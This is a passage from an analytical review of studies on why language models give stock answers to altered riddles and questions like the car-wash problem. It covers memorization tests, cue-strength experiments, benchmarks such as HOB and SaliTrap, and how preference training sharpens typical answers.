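The models got 84.9% of the originals right and 50.7% of the altered riddles. On the altered riddles, 90.8% of their errors came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. The models did respond somewhat to the change, looking for a trick in 83% of their answers to originals and 50% of their answers to altered riddles, where the right figure would have been close to zero. When 100 people answered riddles from the same set, they got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered versions.

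To test whether the models had memorized the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They chose 40% because a shorter opening often doesn't identify the riddle, and a longer one leaves mostly stock phrases such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. They measured how much of the original wording the continuation reproduced in the same order.

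| Model | Originals continued almost word for word | Originals correct | Altered riddles correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
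| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Memorization helped models on the originals and hurt them on the altered versions. When a model's continuation of an original was more accurate by one standard deviation, its odds of answering that original correctly were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of answering the altered version correctly were 0.76 times as high. These changes would raise an accuracy of 85% on the originals to about 89% and lower an accuracy of 50% on the altered versions to about 43%. If a model merely reasoned badly, like the one in the invented example, memorization would still help it on the originals but would not hurt it on the altered versions.

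Still, a loss of about 7 points is small compared with the overall gap of 34, so memorizing the text explains only part of the error. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same number of riddles, but one got 35% of the altered versions right and the other 86%. Evidently, a model can memorize a riddle and still detect that the question has changed. Qwen3.5 397B could continue only one riddle almost word for word, yet it missed about half of the altered versions. It may have memorized the answers without the exact wording, since it often produced close paraphrases.

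The newest models tested in these altered-riddle experiments are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones. Greater ability alone may not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the original riddles but lowest on the altered ones, well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, though Opus 4.6 may do much better with thinking turned on.

### Is it reasonable to look for a trick?

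Fascendini and colleagues consider an objection to calling these errors failures. If nearly every riddle-like question in the training text has a trick answer, it is statistically reasonable for a model to look for a trick in such a question. Under this explanation, unlike the mistyping one, the model may have read the question correctly.

They reply that whether we call it pattern matching or rational inference from the look of the question, the model hasn't evaluated the content to see whether a trick is needed. That seems right as a description of the behavior, but it doesn't quite answer the objection that checking may not be worth the trouble when tricks are so common.

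A better answer to the objection is that a good bet uses all the available evidence, most of which is in the question. If the food is 3 meters away and the rope is 5 meters long, the plain reading works, so there is no longer a reason to expect a trick, even if expecting one was sensible at first. The scoring also partly meets the objection, because the 50.7% figure comes from the lenient scheme, which already accepts some trick answers. The errors are therefore mostly trick answers that the question rules out, and a model gains nothing by betting on those.

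The objection is stronger for questions that are pointless without a trick. Few people would ask "What do you call a fly with wings?" unless they wanted a cleverer answer than "a fly", and the lenient scheme also accepts "zipper". People who answered the same questions usually took them literally, but they were in a psychology experiment and may have read more carefully than they normally would.

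### Several alterations of the same puzzle

*PHANTOM RECALL*, the benchmark by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, has fewer puzzles but alters each several times, giving 149 variants of 25 puzzles. Of the eleven models tested, o3 did best, getting 59.7% of the variants right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five smaller open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B, with InternLM, Llama 3.1 and Phi 4 in between. The paper gives no figures for the unaltered puzzles, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

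One variant offers a condemned man three rooms. The first has a raging fire in a fireplace, the second has trained shooters with loaded guns, and the third has lions that haven't eaten in three days. The intended answer is the room with the fireplace. In the original puzzle, the answer is the room with the lions, because they haven't eaten in three years and are dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all still chose the lions in the variant, explaining that after three days without food they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous. Lions can easily go three days without eating, so the models seem to have started from the memorized answer and produced a false reason for it.

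Another variant is less convincing because its wording is garbled. An ant stands at each corner of a triangle, they all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the task is to find the probability that two collide head-on. If all three walk clockwise, the probability is zero. The models answered 3/4, which is right for the original, where each ant picks a direction at random. But an ant can't randomly pick a direction that is already fixed. One model's answer explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", which is a fair guess at what the writer meant.

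The graders also marked a reply wrong if it differed from the single expected answer, even when it would have solved the puzzle. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting any fur wet, and the expected answer is that the dog is bald. The graders were told to treat a frozen river as irrelevant, however plausible it might be. A frozen river is unlikely on a hot day, but the expected answer isn't obvious either. The scores may therefore exaggerate how often the models were wrong. The test by Malek and colleagues, which included a reworded control, is better evidence that resemblance to the original puzzle caused the errors.

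Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also compared a thinking model from each of three developers with a non-thinking model from the same developer. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but it missed 25 that the older model solved. Each pair consists of two different models, so the improvement can't be attributed to thinking alone.

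To see where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers divided 50 solutions by the open models into steps and classified each step. About half of the steps were sound, and roughly 25–35% reached a wrong conclusion. When a step started from a faulty premise, the most common faults were too little evidence (24–27%) and an assumption that the puzzle didn't support (21–23%), followed by a misstatement of the puzzle's own facts (18–22%). GPT-4o, which classified steps on a larger scale, agreed with human annotators on 71% of the solutions they checked. One would expect unsupported assumptions from a model that fills in details from the original puzzle, but also from a careless solver. The categories don't record whether a faulty idea came from the original puzzle, so this analysis can't establish how many of the errors came from template matching.

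A more careful prompt helped somewhat, but most of the errors remained. The researchers told the models to read the problem twice, work step by step and check the answer against the question. They also told them not to use memorized solutions, unstated assumptions or "standard" interpretations that the text didn't support. InternLM improved the most, from 26.8% to 36.9%, and Llama 3.1 the least, from 30.9% to 35.6%. The prompt combined general advice on careful work with a specific warning about memory, so it's unclear which part produced the gains.

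### Logic puzzles with clues removed

In all of the experiments above, the alteration made the stock answer wrong or unnecessary. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, instead altered puzzles so that the original solution stayed correct but was no longer the only one. They took 48 puzzles from ZebraLogic, a public collection in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house, and removed clues until two, three or four solutions fitted. A model that had memorized the original solution should choose it more often than the others.

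Hou and Tang tested three models for a preference for the original solution and found no clear one. They shuffled the order in which the prompt presented each puzzle and compared the models' answers with a forecast that ignored the puzzle's origin. The original solution appeared more often than forecast for Qwen3-1.7B (by 0.5 points) and gpt-oss-20b (by 0.6 points), and less often for Olmo-3.1-32B (by 0.05 points). The margins of error were about 5 or 6 points, which rules out a strong preference but not a small one.

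It's unknown whether these models saw the puzzles in training. Even if they did, a puzzle in a research dataset appears far less often than a riddle that people have repeated for decades, and the frequency prior predicts a strong tendency to recite the memorized answer only for the riddle. A completed grid is also much harder to memorize than "the horse is named Friday". The result is therefore evidence against the idea that models recite the answer to any puzzle that has appeared online, but it provides little evidence about famous puzzles.

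The models still strongly favored particular solutions. When a puzzle had four solutions, a single one made up 65–78% of a model's valid answers, compared with about 35% for the most common one if the model had chosen evenly at random. Different models often favored the same solution. Much of this came from the order in which the prompt listed the options. When Hou and Tang reversed that order, the share of answers giving the solution the researchers had predicted rose by 33 to 41 percentage points. A model can therefore give the same answer repeatedly, and the same answer as other models, without having memorized it.

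*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) reports a more ambiguous result from newer models. The researchers used 53 published puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver learns how an unfamiliar language works from translated examples. In 46 of them, at least one example contained a word that was needed for some question and appeared in no other example. In a puzzle about Pali, for example, only one example included *hoti*, meaning "is". The researchers deleted such an example and told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to decline any question they now lacked the information to answer.

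The models rarely declined to answer. On 21 of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as well on a damaged version as on the original, even though it had labeled the damaged version unsolvable in a separate test. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. It could have recalled the published answers, but it could also have already learned some Cherokee or worked out the missing word from related forms. Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to separate these possibilities. An unchanged total is also not very surprising, since deleting one example affects only some of a puzzle's questions.

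### Text, style or phrase

Together, the reworded unpuzzles and the completion test are good evidence that both wording and memorization contribute to the errors. It's much less clear which feature of a famous riddle misleads the model. It could be the memorized text of that riddle, the style of riddles in general, or one phrase that the model associates with the stock answer. An altered riddle normally keeps all three, and Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which one is responsible.

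There is some evidence for each. Style alone can't explain o1's chameleon proof, because a general expectation of trickiness wouldn't supply the argument from the original puzzle. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 397B could continue very few riddles word for word, but they still looked for a trick in more than a third of the altered riddles, which suggests that style has its own effect. In the puzzle about the three rooms, the phrase "lions that haven't eaten" may be enough by itself to suggest dead lions.

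Matched pairs could separate these possibilities if researchers changed one feature at a time:

| Version | If memorized text is responsible | If riddle style is responsible | If one phrase is responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A newly invented question in riddle style, with no trick | Few errors | Many errors | Few errors |
| The altered riddle retold as an everyday request, with the phrase kept | Few errors | Few errors | Many errors |
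| The altered riddle with only the phrase paraphrased | Many errors | Many errors | Few errors |

The last version is the hardest to interpret, because paraphrasing a distinctive phrase also makes the memorized text less recognizable. The reworded unpuzzles can't replace any of the three versions. Changing the chameleons to football fans removed both the familiar text and its distinctive phrases, so either removal could have caused the improvement.

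## Experiments that vary one cue in the question

Changing a single phrase or number in a question, rather than rewriting the whole puzzle, shows how much that phrase or number contributes to the answer.

People sometimes summarize the cue explanation by saying that a phrase captures the model's attention. This can mean that the phrase influences the answer more than the rest of the question does, which is a claim about behavior. It can also mean that the model's attention heads, the components that compute attention weights, give the phrase a large weight, which is a claim about mechanism. Neither claim implies the other, because a phrase with a modest weight can still determine the answer if later steps in the model amplify it, and a phrase with a large weight may have no effect.

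Changing the question and recording the answer can test only the claim about behavior, and Li and colleagues limit their conclusions to behavior. To test the claim about mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model, as *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) does for two open-weight models.

### The car-wash question

After the car-wash question spread online, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put it to 53 models through Opper, a company that provides access to many developers' models. On a single try, 42 recommended walking. Over ten tries each, 5 models always answered "drive", 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. The wrong answers gave similar reasons: 50 meters is a short distance, and walking saves fuel and is better for the environment.

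Some models reached the right answer through reasoning that had nothing to do with the car. On its first try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. On the next ten tries, it gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question with either "drive" or "walk", and 71.5% chose "drive". Some of those who chose "walk" may have clicked without reading, but a short distance probably misleads people too.

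Testing a single question can't show which part of it led to the models' answers. The models' explanations mention the distance, but a model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer, since Sonar gave the same reasons for opposite conclusions.

### Fourteen distances

Li and colleagues therefore varied the distance. They tested seven open-weight chat models using the log-odds score s introduced earlier, which is positive when "walk" is the more likely answer. To compute s, they put "Final:" at the start of each model's reply and calculated the probability of each answer coming next, so the score describes the answer a model would give before writing any reasoning.

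The experiment tested 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and averaged the results over five phrasings of the question at each distance. For comparison, it did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

The car has to be at the car wash whether the trip is 10 meters or 10 kilometers. A model that treated this as decisive would favor driving at every distance. On a graph of score against distance, its car-wash curve would be nearly flat and below zero, while its coffee-shop curve would start above zero and fall. A model that ignored the car entirely would produce the same curve for both trips.

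All seven models fell between these two cases. Their car-wash curves had much the same shape as their coffee-shop curves but were lower:

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average shift over all distances | Shortest distance favoring "drive": coffee shop | Shortest distance favoring "drive": car wash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
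| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that preferred driving to the car wash at the shortest distance. Its score for a coffee shop 10 meters away was +0.9, which is a 71% probability of "walk" if we count only the two answers. Its average shift was −2.5, which divides the odds of walking by about 12. Adding the two gives −1.6, or a 17% probability of "walk". This is close to the measured score of −2.1, or 11%.

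Qwen3-32B began to favor driving at 5 kilometers when the trip was for coffee and at 2 kilometers when it was to a car wash. The need to bring the car lowered the distance at which the model favored driving, as heavy rain might, but it still recommended walking to a car wash 1 kilometer away.

GPT-OSS-120B seems to have answered correctly mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking 10 meters, not because it gave more weight to the car. Its shift toward driving was among the smaller ones. Qwen3-4B's shift was four times as large, but it still strongly favored walking because its initial preference for walking short distances was so extreme. The raw numbers aren't strictly comparable, since some models produce more extreme scores than others.

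Separate pieces of evidence add together in log-odds, so we would expect a shift of constant size from a model that combines two considerations, the distance and the car. The slope in the car-wash curve is therefore not a mistake in itself. The model's mistake is to treat a short enough distance as making up for not having the car. If the shift were large enough, the model would give the right answer at every distance despite the slope.

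Li and colleagues also tested two other kinds of question. In one, the cheaper of two businesses couldn't provide the service the user needed, and they varied its price. In the other, the user had to get a large purchase home, and they varied the distance. The curves again tended to follow those of comparison questions without the obstacle, but the shift was larger. Five of six models chose correctly at every price, and four did at every distance.

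The shift is only approximately constant. Qwen3-8B's scores for the two trips differed by 8.8 at 10 meters but by 4.9 on average. The correlations between the two curves were high, from 0.80 to 0.97, but they show only that the curves rise and fall together. A car-wash curve half as steep as the coffee-shop curve would be perfectly correlated with it, even though the gap between them would change with distance.

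The comparison has two other weaknesses. The coffee-shop questions used different wording, and at least one put "only" before the distance, even when the distance was 100 kilometers. That word suggests walking, which may help explain why GPT-OSS-20B never favored driving to the coffee shop.

A model's immediate answer can also differ from the one it gives when it has to write out its reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred "drive" on all six phrasings of the standard car-wash question in this experiment, but it answered "drive" only once in Wunderlich's ten tries, which also asked for its reasoning. The wording and distance differed slightly between the two tests, so the cause is uncertain. Writing about the short distance may have made the model more likely to recommend walking.

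Li and colleagues repeated the sweep with a gas station and a tire shop and got the same kind of curves. The tire shop is a poor example, though, because the expected answer is to drive there with a flat tire. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues list driving on a flat tire as something a sensible answer should rule out.

### Removing the distance or the goal

Li and colleagues also measured how much each part of the car-wash question affected the score. They hid the distance or the goal, made it vaguer, or changed it to point to the opposite answer. For example, "100m" became "100km", and getting the car washed became buying a coffee.

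Changing the distance had a larger effect than changing the goal in 20 of the 21 comparisons, which covered three kinds of change in each of seven models. The effect of the distance ranged from 0.5 to 38 times that of the goal. Most of the largest ratios came from replacing 100 meters with 100 kilometers, a thousandfold change that ought to have a large effect, so Li and colleagues use the ratios only to rank the two parts. The ranking supports the claim about behavior, because the goal should matter more than the distance in this question but mattered less in nearly every case.

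### Stronger and weaker cues

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to test whether this happens in questions other than the car wash one. It contains 500 questions in which nearness, speed, low cost or a suitable-sounding name usually favors one option, and an unstated requirement rules that option out. In one question, a user wants the quickest way to get a 500-pound gun safe upstairs and asks whether to carry it alone or hire movers. Fourteen models answered each question ten times.

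On the main questions with a requirement, 84.2% of the replies were correct. The models did worst when an object had to be present, as in the car wash question, with 61.5% correct. Accuracy on the other four kinds of requirement ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%.

Nineteen of the scenarios came in three versions with cues of different strength. In one family, the car wash was "literally 50 meters from my front door", about a 10-minute walk away, or about 2 miles away. Accuracy rose as the cue became weaker:

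| Cue | Correct replies |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | 70.0% |
| Medium | 76.1% |
| Weak | 84.3% |

Twelve of the 14 models improved at both steps. An earlier version of the paper counted a question as correct only if all ten replies were right, and it found no steady trend (62.8%, 56.2% and 59.6%). The result therefore seems to depend on the scoring and on which scenarios the comparison includes.

Even the steady rise is ambiguous. Many people would drive 2 miles for any errand, so a model that failed to account for the car would also recommend driving more often at that distance than at shorter ones. The higher accuracy shows that the cue affects the answer, but not that a weaker cue helps the model account for the requirement.

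### Requirements that don't apply

A model could correctly answer every HOB question that has a requirement by always choosing the more demanding option, such as hiring the movers, just as it can answer "drive" out of habit. Matched pairs like the one with the gift card can reveal this.

HOB includes such pairs, but they are loosely matched. The version without the requirement differs in length by ten words on average and often has a different goal. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a stricter set of 100 pairs, CORE-100, changing one fact in each pair and keeping the goal and the options the same. In an invented example, the car might be in the user's garage in one version and already at the car wash in the other. The two versions differ in length by at most two words, and at least four of five human raters had to agree on the right option for each.

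Selectivity is the difference between two probabilities:

selectivity = p(demanding option | requirement present) − p(demanding option | requirement absent)

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1, or 100 percentage points. A model that always chooses the demanding option has a selectivity of zero, as does one that never chooses it. Accuracy on the questions with a requirement would be 100% for the first and 0% for the second, although both ignore the fact that matters. The selectivity figures below follow from the published accuracies of ten models, which answered each question seven times:

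| Model | Chose the demanding option when required | Chose it when not required | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 84.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 82.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 81.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 65.2 |
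| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 61.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 41.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column, but it also chose the demanding option in nearly a fifth of its replies when nothing required it. DeepSeek R1 therefore has higher selectivity, despite missing a few requirements. GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-OSS-120B in the first column and slightly worse in the last. The human raters had a selectivity of 86.7 points over all rounds of checking. That comparison favors people somewhat, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose and revise the questions.

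These results count against a simple version of the cue explanation. Both questions in a pair contain the same cue for the easier option, so if the cue dominated, a model would choose that option both times. Going by each model's most frequent answer, this happened in 62 of the 1,000 combinations of model and pair. In 216, the model chose the demanding option both times. The main error in those cases was applying a requirement that wasn't there, which a cue favoring the easier option can't explain.

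Models seem to follow the cue often in only one group of questions, those that require an object to be present, such as the car wash question. In this group, the models chose the demanding option in only 72.9% of their replies, compared with 92.3% to 99.7% for the other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time in this group and always in the other four. Perhaps people so rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash that models learn little about when an object's presence matters.

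Adding a clause that stated the requirement helped the weaker models, raising Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80.4% to 96.7% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87.4% to 98.4%. A clause of matching length and structure that didn't state the requirement changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points, so the improvement came from the information rather than the extra words.

General advice had much less effect. Li and colleagues tested four models with three instructions: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, or break the goal into steps and resources. They registered the twelve comparisons in advance, and only one showed an improvement after correction for the number of tests. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its selectivity by 4.1 points. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 5.6 points, but that result wasn't significant after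 the correction.

Larger gains on the car-wash question itself are hard to compare with these results. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that a structured prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 0% to 85%, and *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that such a prompt lost most of its effect inside a longer one. Both papers tested a question whose answer is always "drive", so a prompt that merely made the model favor driving would have scored just as well.

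### Numbers that invite a calculation

Figures can also be a cue, because they can make an impossible request look like an arithmetic problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* introduces SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 such requests. For example, a user might plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or refuel a battery-electric car at a gas station, and ask for help with the costs, times or route. A good reply points out that the plan can't work. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did this most often, for 54.8% of the requests, while eight models did it for fewer than 30%.

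The researchers tried the requests on four strong models that were also among the 12 in the final test. They rewrote requests that were too easy and kept versions that produced failures, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models make such mistakes in ordinary use.

The models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers, in all four types of impossibility in the benchmark. The cue explanation predicts this, but the evidence is weaker than that from the distance sweep because the researchers compared different requests instead of adding numbers to the same one. The requests with more numbers may also have been harder to recognize as impossible for other reasons.

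Models often pointed out that a request was impossible but went along with it anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases, while it pointed out the problem and declined in 27.1%. When the researchers took replies in which four models had pointed out the problem but complied, and asked about the impossible step by itself, the models rejected it more than 90% of the time.

The paper concludes that the original framing suppresses knowledge the models have. That is plausible for these replies, but all of them had already mentioned the problem, which showed that the models knew about it. The test reveals little about the replies that never mentioned the problem.

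### Token bias

Researchers were studying the effect of single words before the car-wash question appeared. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a token bias when changing certain words, but not the logic, shifts its answers in a predictable direction.

Their main example is the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. It describes a woman who cares deeply about social justice and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

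Jiang and colleagues gave models a solved example of the Linda problem and then a new problem with the same logic. When they rewrote the example to be about "Bob", every model did worse on the new problem. But in problems about a celebrity such as Taylor Swift, the models did better when an ordinary name like Lauren replaced the famous one. Changing the animals in a well-known puzzle about racing 25 horses to bunnies also lowered accuracy, although the solution stayed the same.

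The statistical test uses only the pairs on which the two versions gave different results. Let a be the number of pairs that the model got right only with the original words, and b the number that it got right only with the new ones. If the words made no difference, a and b should be about equal, and the test measures how far apart they are:

z = (b − a) ÷ √(a + b)

In an invented example, if a is 60 and b is 30 in a set of 500 pairs, z is about −3.2. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than 2 of 1,000 experiments, but accuracy would have fallen by only 6 percentage points. With enough pairs, even a tiny effect would pass this test, so it can show that a name affects accuracy but not that the effect is large. The test is also not enough to support the paper's broader conclusion that most models rely on such patterns instead of genuine reasoning. The models tested,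 which include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, are old by now.

Jiang and colleagues changed words that shouldn't matter and kept the right answer the same, which is almost the reverse of an altered riddle. If a model depends on familiar words, it should do worse when those words are removed from an original problem, and it should give the stock answer when they remain in an altered one. The name "Linda" probably also helps the model identify the type of problem, which is useful as long as the type is right.

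### Errors without a memorized answer

When the car-wash question first spread, the models had no memorized answer to recite, but they still failed, and their scores varied with the distance stated in the question. So a wrong answer to an altered riddle isn't enough to show that the model was reciting, since a cue in the question could have produced that answer on its own.

Fascendini and colleagues found that models did worse on altered riddles when they had memorized the original text more accurately. The cue explanation alone doesn't predict this, so experiments that vary one cue don't establish that cues cause most errors on altered riddles.

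Researchers could measure both influences in one experiment by varying a cue across a range of values. In the puzzle about three rooms, for instance, they could vary how long the lions had gone without food, from one day to three years, and test each duration in both the familiar wording and a newly written story. If the familiar wording raised the log-odds of the lions' room by a similar amount at every duration, that amount would be a fair estimate of the memorized text's effect. The scores for the new story would show the effect of the lions' hunger alone.

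Researchers can no longer use the car-wash question to show that a cue is enough, because the question is now famous and "drive" is its stock answer. A newer model may answer it correctly from memory, and may also recommend driving to the car wash to buy a gift card, which would be an ordinary template-matching error. To study cues alone, researchers need new questions. Li and colleagues wrote new scenarios for HOB and found none of them word for word in the public web-text indexes they searched.

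### Whether the cue is a frequency prior

Someone who favors the frequency prior can reply that the cue's effect is another example of it. People who write about going 50 meters usually walk, so a model trained on their text learns to associate short distances with walking. Even if the model has never seen the car-wash question, it has seen the question's most conspicuous part, the short distance, many times.

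Hu and colleagues give this reply a mathematical form. Suppose that the wording of a question can strengthen or weaken any of the model's associations by at most a factor of B. Then

odds of the shortcut answer ≥ (prior weight of the shortcut ÷ prior weight of associations that respect the requirement) ÷ B²

If B is 10, the shortcut is the more likely answer whenever its prior weight is more than 100 times that of the alternatives. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model may also take the shortcut at smaller ratios. Hu and colleagues also report wrong answers to 211 of 500 everyday questions with a hidden requirement, which suggests that these errors extend well beyond one viral example.

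The reply is probably right about where much of the cue's strength comes from. The coffee-shop curves fit it well, since they mostly reflect how people really travel. But the reply changes the frequency prior's claim. The original claim is that the model favors a whole problem and its answer because that combination was common in training text. That claim predicts errors on altered versions of famous problems. The new claim is that the model favors an action because it was common alongside a phrase. The car-wash question supports only this new claim, which predicts errors wherever the phrase occurs.

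These experiments also don't establish that the association comes from pretraining. None of them included a count of how often short distances occur with walking in the models' training text, and Li and colleagues ran their distance sweep only on chat models. The wrong answers in Wunderlich's test often described walking as a way to save fuel and help the environment, which is advice that raters might reward. Preference training could therefore have strengthened the association or even created much of it. Running the same 14 distances on a base model and on the chat model built from it would show how much of the preference for walking was already in the base model.

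## Models compared before and after preference training

To interpret a comparison between a base model and its chat model, we need to know how preference training should change a model's probabilities. In the standard theory, this change is fairly simple.

### From comparisons to a reward

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that developers use people's rankings of responses to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores higher.

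The reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x. In the usual version, called the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first response's reward is 1 higher, and to 88% if that reward is 2 higher.

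Developers don't simply maximize the reward, because the model might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They also penalize the language model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. The best possible compromise has a known form:

new(y | x) ∝ old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Here old(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x before preference training, and new(y | x) is the probability afterward. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward change the model more. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side must still be divided by its total over all responses to make the probabilities add up to one.

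The formula multiplies the old odds between two responses by exp(reward difference ÷ β), so preference training adds the reward difference divided by β to their log-odds.

This is enough to produce a scripted response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a balanced non-answer to 10% of trolley problems and a direct answer to the rest. If raters' preferences give the non-answer a reward advantage of 1, and β is 0.25, its odds rise by a factor of e⁴ (about 55), from 1:9 to about 6:1. After training, the model gives the non-answer 86% of the time, so a response it used to give rarely has become its usual one.

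However, the formula applies to each prompt separately. If the non-answer had no advantage when the second track was empty, ideal training would leave its probability at 10%. So the formula explains how a response becomes common, but not why a model would give it almost regardless of the details. One possible reason is that the reward model's scores don't reflect the changed detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' biases partly to accidental patterns in the comparisons, which training can magnify. Another possible reason is that the language model generalizes too broadly because it was trained on many real dilemmas and few or no altered ones.

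### Raters' preference for typical text

Preference training can also strengthen a habit from pretraining. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this "typicality bias" affects their ratings. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log old(y | x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the response's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε is a noise term that depends only on the prompt. They use the old model's log-probability as a measure of how typical a response is.

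Putting this reward into the previous formula gives a factor of exp(α × log old ÷ β), which is the old probability raised to the power α ÷ β. The formula already contains the old probability once, so the powers add. The noise term is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels out. The result is

new(y | x) ∝ old(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

The derivation is correct, and γ is greater than 1 whenever α is greater than zero. For example, if α is 0.6 and β is 0.3, γ is 3. If two equally useful answers start at 60% and 40%, cubing gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives about 77% and 23%.

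| Probability of an answer before training | After training, at power 3 |
| --- | --- |
| 40% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 80% | 98% |
| 95% | 99.99% |

Preference training could amplify a frequency prior in this way. In the earlier toy calculation, the odds of the stock answer were 20 to 1. Raised to the power 3, they become 8,000 to 1 if raters give the correct answer no extra reward. Evening the odds would then take a reward advantage of about 9β for the correct answer, compared with 3β if raters had no typicality bias.

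But the same mechanism helps when the base model already gives the correct answer a higher probability. In the toy case where the stock answer had a probability of 29%, cubing lowers it to 6%. Amplification alone should therefore make chat models answer more consistently, whether rightly or wrongly, but not necessarily make more template-matching errors overall.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a public dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated strength of this bias, α, was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base. An α of 0.57 means that raters prefer a response about 64% of the time if its log-probability per token is one unit higher than the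 other's.

That is good evidence of a preference for typical text, though a typical response may also be clearer than an equally correct but less typical one, in which case raters are right to prefer it. The estimates can't be used to calculate γ, because they are based on the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Developers also often begin preference training from a model that has already learned from demonstrations, so the "old" model may not be the base model.

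### Narrower answers after training

If γ is well above 1, chat models should repeat themselves more than base models. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and told the same one each time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds the same narrowing in the scores that models convert into probabilities, even when the models can correctly describe the range of answers they should give.

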